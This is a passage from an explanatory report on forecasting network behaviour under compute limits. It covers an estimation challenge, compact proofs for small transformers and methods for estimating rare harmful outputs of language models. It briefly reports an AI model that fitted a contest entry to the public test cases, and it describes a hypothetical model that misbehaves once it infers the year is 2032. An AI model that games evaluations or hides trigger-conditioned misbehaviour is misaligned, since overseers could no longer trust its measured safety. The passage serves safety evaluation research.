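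For most of Phase 1, the two leading scores, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were far better than participants could explain. The lower one was almost 7,000 times better than plain sampling. The underlying MSEs were a few times 10⁻⁹, which is close to the noise in AIcrowd's reference answers. Two entrants estimated that noise at 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing the variance of a single run, about 0.04, by the billion runs behind each answer gives 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is closer to the lower estimate. A measured error below the noise would mean that a program had matched the random errors in AIcrowd's sample as well as the true averages.

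AIcrowd removed both entries when it recalculated the public scores in August. One of the entrants reappeared in the middle of the ranking, according to jamesrahenry, who found no technical explanation for the original results.

The new leader, ednacob, scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, 35 times better than plain sampling, and has not published a method either. The entry's MSE is about five times lower than that of the fixed directions. jamesrahenry suggests that one legitimate way to reach this error is to choose better weights for the estimates from the 129 sets of directions, which the published methods weight almost equally. andrei_bulzan fitted the weights for each network to some of the true answers, and this removed about 82% of the error on outputs left out of the fitting. Without the true answers, andrei_bulzan could remove only about 1%. ednacob may have found the right weights from the network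 alone, but there is no public evidence of this.

### Why a compute cap needs fresh networks

Phase 1 entrants could also improve their scores by learning about the 50 public test networks. marius_binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to a submission that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. This pattern is very unlikely to be chance, though it doesn't prove what the program was doing. An AI model working on another participant's entry fitted it to the public test cases, and the participant banned the practice after a second model detected it. jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, describes entrants who used hundreds of submissions to learn the features of the public networks.

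Even entrants who do none of this can overestimate their progress. The team skibidi toilet found that errors vary by about 75% from one network to the next, so an average over 50 networks varies by about 11%. A team that makes hundreds of submissions and keeps the best one can appear to improve by 33% to 39% through luck. In one internal test, choosing the most favourable random orientation of the fixed directions gave skibidi toilet an apparent gain of 17.7%. The team attributed the entire gain to luck and rejected it. Its final program scored 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ on the public networks but a worse 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 fresh ones. The public networks also seem unusually easy. Another participant drew 20,000 random sets of 50 from the larger public collection, and only 0.19% of them had an average error as low.

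A cap on the compute used for the forecast can't prevent entrants from computing answers beforehand. If the 50 test networks were known, an entrant could run billions of inputs through them and store the 12,800 average outputs in a small file. The program could then make nearly perfect forecasts with hardly any operations. Testing on new networks makes the file useless. A regulator can't replace a developer's model with a new one, so it would need new test questions, different enough from the old ones that stored answers don't help.

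AIcrowd's final ranking, which decides the score prizes, uses newly generated networks. The organisers explained, in the same forum topic as marius_binner's question, that each team may select up to two submissions for this ranking. For Phase 2, they also planned to correct known errors in the FLOP counts and regrade the affected submissions before teams choose.

No final results for either phase appear to be public. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 submissions when it opened Phase 2, with a deadline of 17 October 2026. A participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The unpublished methods may still become public, because a team must release its code under an open-source licence to receive a prize, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

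## Proof cost against tightness: verified bounds on small transformers

The White-Box Estimation Challenge combines accuracy and compute into one score. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reported the two separately in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They predicted the same behaviour in 102 ways, using very different amounts of compute, and plotted the results. Their plot is probably the fullest published example of an accuracy-budget curve.

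Each of the team's predictions is a proof that a network's accuracy on a task is at least some figure, such as 70%. The proof's cost is the FLOP needed to check it, and its quality is how close the guaranteed figure comes to the true accuracy. The team built the proofs using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. ARC funded the project. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's own research as a similar combination of proof and mechanistic interpretability, but with mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language.

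### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks are very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each one takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the component that sets how much each number influences the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. On average, the networks give the correct answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

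The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 39, 7, the 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 39, the other two get practically none, and the network outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention that depends on order, average accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

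### Three ways to prove it

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. It uses no knowledge of the mechanism and gives the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that a one-layer network of this kind can't fail on a complicated sequence unless it also fails on a simpler one. The researchers therefore only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. To cover 10, 40, 25, 12, for instance, they check sequences made up of 40, 12 and 10, and sequences made up of 40, 12 and 25. If the network answers 40 on all of these, it also answers 40 on the original. The number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and each case takes little computation because intermediate results are stored.

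The other 100 proofs are sub-cubic and rely on more of the mechanism. The head pays so little attention to numbers far below the largest that the proofs don't need to check them one by one. The researchers choose a gap, say 3, and take the worst case over all numbers at least 3 below the largest. If another number in the sequence is closer than that, they count the sequence as an error even if the network gets it right. In the network they studied most closely, about 7% of the sequences count as errors under this rule.

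Taking the worst case of each part of a network separately can give a very loose bound. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when a certain number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. The total is always zero, but adding the worst case of each part gives −20, as if the number were even and odd at once. The researchers avoid much of this looseness by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy for about the same compute.

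| Proof | FLOP to check | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention and cheaper error bounds | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 31.6% | 4,000 |

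(The researchers rounded the FLOP counts and the last column to powers of two.)

A forecaster who knows nothing about a network's mechanism can still prove a bound on its accuracy by running it on some of the inputs. Running it on half of them proves an accuracy of up to 50%, and running it on none proves 0%, as Gross explained to Daniel Filan in the interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). The accuracy that can be proved this way rises in proportion to the number of inputs run, up to the brute-force proof, which runs them all. Understanding the mechanism allows a proof to reach a higher bound with the same compute. At two operations per weight and token, the cubic proof takes as much compute as about 500 runs, which alone would prove an accuracy of only 0.003%.

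By the same rule, running every sequence takes about 10¹² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the team's own estimate. Dividing the compute for the low-compute proofs by the team's estimate would therefore give a ratio over a hundred times smaller than dividing by the rule's figure.

The proofs that take little compute are poor forecasts of the true accuracy. Sampling 500 random sequences would estimate it to within about 0.1 percentage points, though without any guarantee. The proofs cover every possible sequence, and the method can also bound the accuracy for any other mix of the same inputs.

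The brute-force proof quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer. Gross and colleagues tried their strategies on another 604 networks, which read 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For networks that read 20 numbers, the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% and takes less than two minutes. Running a network on every 20-number sequence would take about 4 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, roughly 10²¹ times the compute used to train GPT-3, so a cap set at even a tiny share of the brute-force compute would not restrict any forecaster.

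All these counts include the compute needed to check a proof, but not to find it. For the sub-cubic proofs, someone has to work out how large the gap must be in each case. The researchers admit that the obvious way to do this takes longer than brute force, though they think it would be easy to speed up. The counts include only storing and verifying the resulting list of gaps. If a regulator also counted the compute used to find a proof, the proofs that take the least compute to check could take more in total than running the network on every input.

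### Measuring understanding separately

The last column of the table gives the team's measure of understanding, called unexplained dimensionality. It counts the values that someone would still have to look up in the network if all the proof's assumptions about structure were correct. For example, a table with two numbers for each of 64 inputs counts as 128. The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one table with 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values. The cubic proof replaces that table with a few small ones, mostly 64 by 64.

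Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. The researchers conclude that compact proofs both need and provide understanding. However, the two measures would probably be correlated anyway, because looking up a value takes some computation. The correlation also fails among the proofs that use the least compute, where simplifying the attention halves the number of unexplained values but doesn't save any compute. One reason is that the researchers found no low-compute way to check the part of the network that copies numbers into the output, so every proof still has to include that calculation in full.

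Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression, where a shorter description of a model leaves more out unless the model can be compressed without loss. Within one type of proof, though, a more faithful description gives a tighter bound.

They tested this with the simplified attention, which keeps only the strongest pattern in the table of attention scores. On average, that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. Networks with a higher ratio usually had a tighter guarantee for the same compute. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

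### Small errors with a large worst case

The sub-cubic proofs lose much of their accuracy to structureless errors, the small residues left after the researchers remove every pattern they can describe. These residues look like random noise and have little effect on the network's answers, but a proof has to allow for the worst effect they could have.

The worst case can be far larger than the typical one. If 10,000 leftover numbers each have size 0.01 and random signs, the size of their sum is typically about 1. But a proof must allow for a sum of 100 unless it shows that the signs differ. When the result feeds into another calculation that has its own leftovers, the overestimates multiply.

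In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two attention scores. Multiplying the matrices out gives the true maximum, 1.85 in the main network, but a proof that uses less compute has to avoid that multiplication. On the same scale, changing a number by one changes the score by about 7.

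| Method of bounding the remainder | Bound | Equivalent in steps of size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Add up the largest differences within rows, after some multiplication | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Do the same without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply together the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | about 400 |

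The last column shows why this weakens the guarantee so much. If the remainder could be as large as 43, the proof can't rule out that the network pays more attention to a 34 than to a 40. A bound of 2,732 is too loose to show which of any two numbers in the range gets more attention. For the main network, the strategy that avoids the most multiplication in the attention scores guaranteed only 29%, compared with 64% for a similar strategy that does some of that multiplication.

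These networks have only one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that many deeper networks also lack a short, human-understandable explanation of why the noise doesn't build up. They suggest replacing worst cases with typical ones, which is close to ARC's approach.

### The forecaster's knowledge or the network's noise

A low guarantee under a fixed compute ratio could be due to the forecaster or the network. The averaging trick clearly reflects the forecaster's skill, since it doubled the guarantee for the same networks with about the same compute. But skill doesn't explain the differences between the 151 networks, because the same people applied the same proof to all of them. Networks with a cleaner attention pattern generally got higher guarantees, so a developer with a slightly noisier network would get a lower mark for equally good work.

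Gross and colleagues mostly treat a loose bound as a sign that the researchers are missing something. That is reasonable if there is something to find. In Gross's experience with another network, which does modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face), every obstacle to a shorter proof turned out to be something he hadn't understood. But if the noise has no short explanation, scoring by a strict ratio penalizes the forecaster for not knowing something that nobody could know.

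A regulator could get some idea of which it is by asking for the same proof on a copy of the network with the unexplained remainder removed. If the copy performs just as well and its guarantee is much higher, the noise was the problem. Gross told Filan that keeping only the main attention pattern probably makes these networks slightly more accurate. The developer would then have to deploy the cleaned copy, because the guarantee wouldn't apply to the original.

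Gross was also advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress such noise, which would reward developers for building predictable models, as Turner had hoped. Suppressing noise works only if it has no function. Some of what looks like noise in one calculation is useful in another, and removing it would damage the network. Gross thinks developers would have to arrange these overlapping parts systematically, so that a short proof could show how little they interfere.

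### Towards larger networks

Later work has made the proofs easier to produce but has not made them tight for language models. Two follow-ups again studied small mathematical tasks. Chun Hei Yip, Gross and others analysed a multilayer perceptron, a component the first paper had left out, in a network that does modular addition. Gross said that the proof needs little more computation than reading the weights and the data once each, but the guarantee was loose. The network in effect approximates an area by adding up boxes, and the team couldn't explain why the boxes it uses work so well. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross studied a wider family of mathematical operations and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

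People had to write all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof starts from the loss that the model would have if this description were perfect, then adds a bound on the description's errors. If the error after one layer is at most ε, the bound after the next layer is

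K × ε + the new error in that layer

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. This is where small errors build up again. With K = 3, an error of 0.001 grows to 59 over ten layers even if no layer adds a new one.

The team worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for individual perceptron layers, but none for the whole model. Their main result concerns the error that arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising the other features' input during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's activity, and to 92% with a 25% increase in that error. The team did not change the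 model, so some of the original overlap between features came from the crosscoder.

Such a proof may also take a lot of compute. Gross estimated that it would have to check every pair of features, and that each check would take about as much compute as one run. The story model's crosscoder has 1,536 features, which makes about 2.4 million pairs, so the proof would save compute only on a data set with well over that many inputs. In 2025, Gross told Filan that he hadn't worked out whether the method would beat brute force.

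*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. It measures the explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by how much compute the proof requires. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification on image models to find a small part of the network that provably agrees with the whole over a continuous range of inputs. This guarantees that the explanation is faithful within that range, rather than guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on a task.

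Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about large models as companies deploy them now, except proofs that work by running the model and skipping near-duplicate inputs. He sees a chance of better proofs only where the stakes are so high that a developer would change the model to make them possible.

### One result or a whole curve

Chan's idea of making a separate prediction for each compute budget matters most when two forecasters' curves cross. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 99%, and each forecaster submits a guarantee at each of four budgets.

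| Compute allowed | Anna's guarantee | Ben's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ FLOP | 65% | 5% |
| 10⁷ FLOP | 70% | 40% |
| 10⁸ FLOP | 72% | 90% |
| 10⁹ FLOP | 72% | 97% |

Anna knows the main mechanism but can't bound the leftover noise. Ben knows only that the network treats certain groups of inputs alike, and he checks one case from each group. Anna wins under a cap of 10⁷ FLOP and Ben under a cap of 10⁸. A regulator could also see from the full curves what each of them lacks. Anna gains almost nothing from a hundred times more compute after the second row, so a higher cap wouldn't help her. Ben uses compute in place of knowledge, and his method will probably fail on a network with many more kinds of input.

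If one forecaster's curve lies above the other's at every budget, that forecaster is better. When the curves cross, someone has to decide how much weight to give each budget, because the ranking depends on it. Averaged over all four budgets, Anna scores 70% and Ben 58%, but if the regulator drops the smallest budget as unrealistic, Ben wins by 76% to 71%.

The same problem arises with real results. Filan suggested scoring a set of proofs by the area under its curve. Using only the brute-force, cubic and main sub-cubic proofs from the table, the area is about 95% of the maximum on a linear compute scale, because nearly all of that scale lies to the right of the cubic proof. On a logarithmic scale, it is 51% if the scale starts at one FLOP and 88% if it starts at a million. Gross objected that much of the missing area is unattainable, since nobody can establish much with the compute of a single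 run. He would rather compare a curve with the best that any proof could achieve, but nobody knows what that is.

Gross and colleagues limited the extra work of producing a curve by combining a few options into 100 variants. They could also safely pick the best guarantee for each network, because a valid proof can't be right by luck. A regulator using ordinary forecasts would have to guard against lucky ones by collecting the predictions for every budget before releasing any results.

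A regulator that has to approve or reject a model could publish the curve and set pass marks at two budgets in advance. If it required 60% at 10⁷ FLOP and 90% at 10⁹, Anna would fail for lack of detail and Ben for relying too much on compute. With a single budget, either could pass if the regulator happened to choose a budget that suited them.

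## Rare outputs: when the ratio depends on how often a behaviour occurs

A pass mark that suits a common behaviour can be useless for a rare one, and some of the outputs that worry regulators most are very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give about one a day if it receives a million queries a day. Ten thousand runs are plenty for estimating how often a model refuses requests, but far too few for estimating how often a behaviour this rare occurs.

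### The arithmetic of rarity

If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, 10,000 runs give about a 1% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires about three million runs (3/p).

Estimating the rate takes more. For small p, the typical error of sampling is about √(p/N), so as a fraction of p it is

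1 / √(pN)

Here pN is the expected number of occurrences. A typical error of 10% therefore requires a hundred expected occurrences, or 100 million runs for a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 10,000 runs show it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a typical error of 10% of the rate | 10,000 runs as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
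| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 5 | 100 | 10,000% |
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 300 | 9,900 | about 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million | 100 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 3 billion | 100 billion | 0.00001% |

For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, 10,000 answers take 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times as much as the 1,000-question test. As the last column shows, the compute ratio for this same budget can be 10,000% or a tiny fraction of 1%, depending only on the behaviour.

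Angell and colleagues measured how much a test with few runs can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available chat model. When the model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer.

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

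Low-probability estimation means estimating such rates with too few runs to observe the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied it at ARC, before ARC turned to random networks, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens, and came in eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, and English and Spanish words. The rare behaviour was the model choosing one particular token, out of 48,262, as the most likely next token.

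To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got about 65,536 runs, 0.0015% of the number used to find the true probabilities. Phase 2 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge later allowed the same number. With this budget, plain sampling has about an even chance of seeing the most common targets and less than a 0.01% chance of seeing the rarest, so Wu and Hilton treated it as equivalent to guessing the same constant every time.

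Even 4.3 billion runs leave some noise in the reference values. A one-in-a-billion token appears about four times, so its measured frequency is typically off by about half its true value.

One of the two types of method was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target comes up more often, and corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose a model outputs the target only when its input ends in a certain symbol, which happens once in a million inputs. The forecaster could draw inputs that end in this symbol half the time. These inputs are now 500,000 times as common as before, so each occurrence of the target counts as 1/500,000. If 500 of 1,000 runs produce the target, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/500,000, or one in a million. But if a second symbol also triggers the target and the new distribution almost never includes it, the estimate will usually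 be too low.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs instead of searching for inputs that trigger the target. It records the activations just before the output and estimates how often the target would get the highest score if the activations followed a simple pattern. The better version splits each set of activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial cases. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score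 and the highest score.

The score was the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives averages over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
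| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation with two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, but its estimates were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 is what it would have got if every estimate had been about four times too low, or if every estimate had been about eleven times too high.

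The methods' compute also differed more than the budget suggests. Importance sampling needs new runs for every target token, while extrapolation can reuse the same runs for all of them. For 256 targets, importance sampling needs at least 16.8 million runs, or 0.4% of the number used to obtain the true values, compared with 0.0015% for extrapolation. Importance sampling must also compute gradients, which the run count doesn't include.

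### Later methods

Importance sampling returns zero if none of its sampled inputs triggers the target, and an estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a real forecaster wouldn't have the true probabilities. They rescored the methods on the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero.

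They also added a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a 10% chance of following the one before, all six have a one-in-a-million chance. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the better extrapolation method on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better, because its estimates tend to be too high. A regulator's choice of loss can therefore determine which forecaster scores best.

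Other researchers keep the query fixed and estimate how often a model's random answers to it show a rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues sample from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight the results. They matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, their reference estimates used only 10,000 answers, which would contain an average of one harmful answer at that rate.

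Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also use a modified copy, and count the compute for training it. They tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could check the results best, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities below one in ten million, a compute ratio of roughly 0.1%. After training the copy of the smaller model, they needed 128 answers to get 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average.

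Both methods are still forms of sampling, so a developer could use them without learning why the model misbehaves.

### Multiplying the chances of independent conditions

Knowing a model's structure could save far more compute. In an example from ARC, a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the forecaster knows from the structure of the model and the program that the conditions are independent. The forecaster can therefore multiply the three probabilities to get the chance that all three hold, 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

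Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see such an output. ARC says that separately estimating how often each of the three conditions is met would take about three million runs in total. If the forecaster checks all three conditions on every run, three million runs give a 95% chance of seeing any particular condition met at least once. Reducing the typical error in each rate to 10% takes 100 million runs, and the product of the three rates then has a typical error of about 17%.

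This saving depends entirely on independence. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Three neurons might each respond to a different sign of the date, such as the president's name, and the model might misbehave only if all three fire. The signs could be independent in test documents with randomly chosen details, but they would appear together in real documents from 2032.

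Even slight dependence between the conditions can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that one in 10,000 occurrences of each condition has a common cause that produces all three. The chance of all three is then 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the product of their separate probabilities. The forecaster is very unlikely to discover this mistake by sampling, because three million runs have only a 0.03% chance of including such a case. If the conditions rule each other out, the product is too high, because the true probability is zero. The forecaster therefore needs to understand the structure of the model and its inputs well enough to justify assuming independence.

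Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method also assumed independence, but on weaker grounds. It splits the activations into uncorrelated parts, which can still depend on each other. A number drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, yet completely determines it. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, its estimates improved for a while but remained worse than those from importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption, which extra runs can't correct. Parulekar and Liu found that the method's overestimates were worst for the rarest tokens.

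Independence also helps less if one part matters much more than the other. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour, Wu and Hilton's formulas for an idealised case give about 32,000 runs if the two parts matter equally and 100,000 if one matters twice as much. If only one part matters, the method needs a billion runs, as many as plain sampling.

### From a small test to deployment scale

A developer may care less about one query than about the worst of all the queries that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this worst case from a much smaller set of test queries. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer shows the behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies its logarithm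 by roughly the same factor. The forecaster fits this pattern to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to the number of queries users will send.

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third at 1 in 10,000 queries and again at 1 in 100,000, it reaches about 1.8. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

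Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries in a simulated deployment, a ratio of between 0.1% and 10%. To forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries, which lowered the smallest ratio to 0.02%. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, whereas their method uses only the highest-scoring ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

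| What they forecast | Error when extending the highest values | Error with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

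The ratio of queries can be very different from the ratio of compute. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated only the probability of one exact answer, which takes a single forward pass. But a model can word harmful instructions in many ways, so the researchers had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query to cover them. A test with 100 queries then requires 10,000 to 50,000 answers, while a deployment with 10,000 queries produces 10,000. The query ratio is 1%, but the compute ratio is 100% or more. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as one way to reduce the compute needed. Angell and colleagues have since used their estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test set.

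### Regularity without understanding

A forecaster can use this method without looking inside the model. It relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random quantities under fairly general conditions, whatever produces them. An accurate forecast is good evidence that harmful answers follow a regular pattern across this kind of query, but little evidence that the forecaster knows why some queries get harmful answers and others don't.

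Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a query without hostile intent can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing with present-day queries might also reveal nothing about what a model would do in 2032.

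A regulator who wants evidence of understanding could ask the developer to predict how a particular rewording will change the probability, before anyone samples answers to the new version, because the fitted curve can't be used to make that prediction.

### Changing the budget or the score

One way to treat behaviours of different rarity alike is to set the compute budget by the expected number of occurrences. If the limit were 0.01 expected occurrences, a forecaster could use the compute of 10,000 runs for a one-in-a-million behaviour and ten million runs for a one-in-a-billion behaviour. In both cases, a forecaster who spent the whole budget running the model would have a 99% chance of never seeing the behaviour. The rule makes no sense for common behaviours. For a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs, it would allow only enough compute to generate 40 tokens of a 2,000-token answer.

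It also requires the regulator to know the rate that the forecaster is supposed to predict. The regulator could instead base the budget on the highest rate it would accept. If this is one in a million, the forecaster gets a budget of 10,000 runs and has to predict whether the true rate is higher or lower. Confirming a forecast of "lower" with 95% confidence would take three million answers without a single occurrence. For the 100-billion-parameter model, generating them would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 300 times the forecaster's budget.

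The regulator could also keep the budget fixed and score relative error. Squared error is a poor choice for rare behaviours because always answering "zero" scores very well. If the true rate is one in a million, "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹². A forecaster who studies the model and estimates two in a million gets the same score, and one who estimates three in a million has four times the squared error. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs has an average squared error a hundred times that of "zero", because about 1% of the time the behaviour appears in the sample and the estimate is then one in 10,000 or more. "Zero" therefore meets ARC's standard of matching sampling at every budget below about a million runs.

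A score based on the ratio between the estimate and the truth avoids this. Yang and colleagues report how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of attempts, so a good average doesn't conceal occasional large errors. The regulator would still have to forbid answers of zero or give them a large but finite penalty, as Parulekar and Liu do. It should also compare forecasters with a sensible constant guess. If everyone knows that the rates lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, a forecaster who always answers 10⁻⁷ is never off by more than a factor of 100. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, the best constant had less than twice the loss of the best method.

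## Long answers: predicting the outcome from the prompt

The length of an answer can change the ratio as much as the rarity of a behaviour does. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and its activations at that point may already indicate how the answer will turn out. A forecaster who works from these activations needs compute for the prompt but not for the answer. If the prompt has P tokens, the answer has L, and every token takes the same compute, the ratio of the forecast to the full run is

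P / (P + L)

The table applies this to a 500-token prompt.

| Length of the answer in tokens | Compute for the prompt, as a share of the full run | What a 10% cap covers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 55 tokens of the prompt |
| 500 | 50% | 100 tokens of the prompt |
| 4,500 | 10% | the whole prompt |
| 20,000 | 2.4% | the prompt and 1,550 tokens of the answer |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | the prompt and 99,550 tokens of the answer |

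A 10% cap therefore allows the forecast for a 20,000-token answer and forbids it for a 50-token answer, although the forecaster does the same work in both cases. Attention widens the gap, because tokens late in a long answer take more compute than early ones. If the forecaster stops after 18 of the network's 32 layers, the ratio falls to 1.4% for the long answer and 51% for the short one, so the short answer's forecast is still far above the cap.

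### Probes on the last token of the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, made such forecasts with linear probes, which are small classifiers that only multiply each of a network's activations by a weight and add up the results. The probes took as input Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, after 18 of its 32 layers. The model had to write an explanation and then an answer, and the probe had to predict that answer before the model wrote the first word.

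The experiments used 27 datasets, which covered multiple-choice questions, the sentiment and topic of texts, toxic comments and fact-checking. The multiple-choice questions were cut down to two options, so guessing would predict half of the model's answers.

The probes did not have to make a prediction every time. Ashok and May used conformal prediction, a family of methods that use examples with known outcomes to decide how confident a predictor must be before it commits itself. Their version works as follows:

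1. They apply the trained probe to a separate set of prompts for which they already have the model's answers.
2. They look for the lowest confidence level at which the probe's predictions are right at least 90% of the time.
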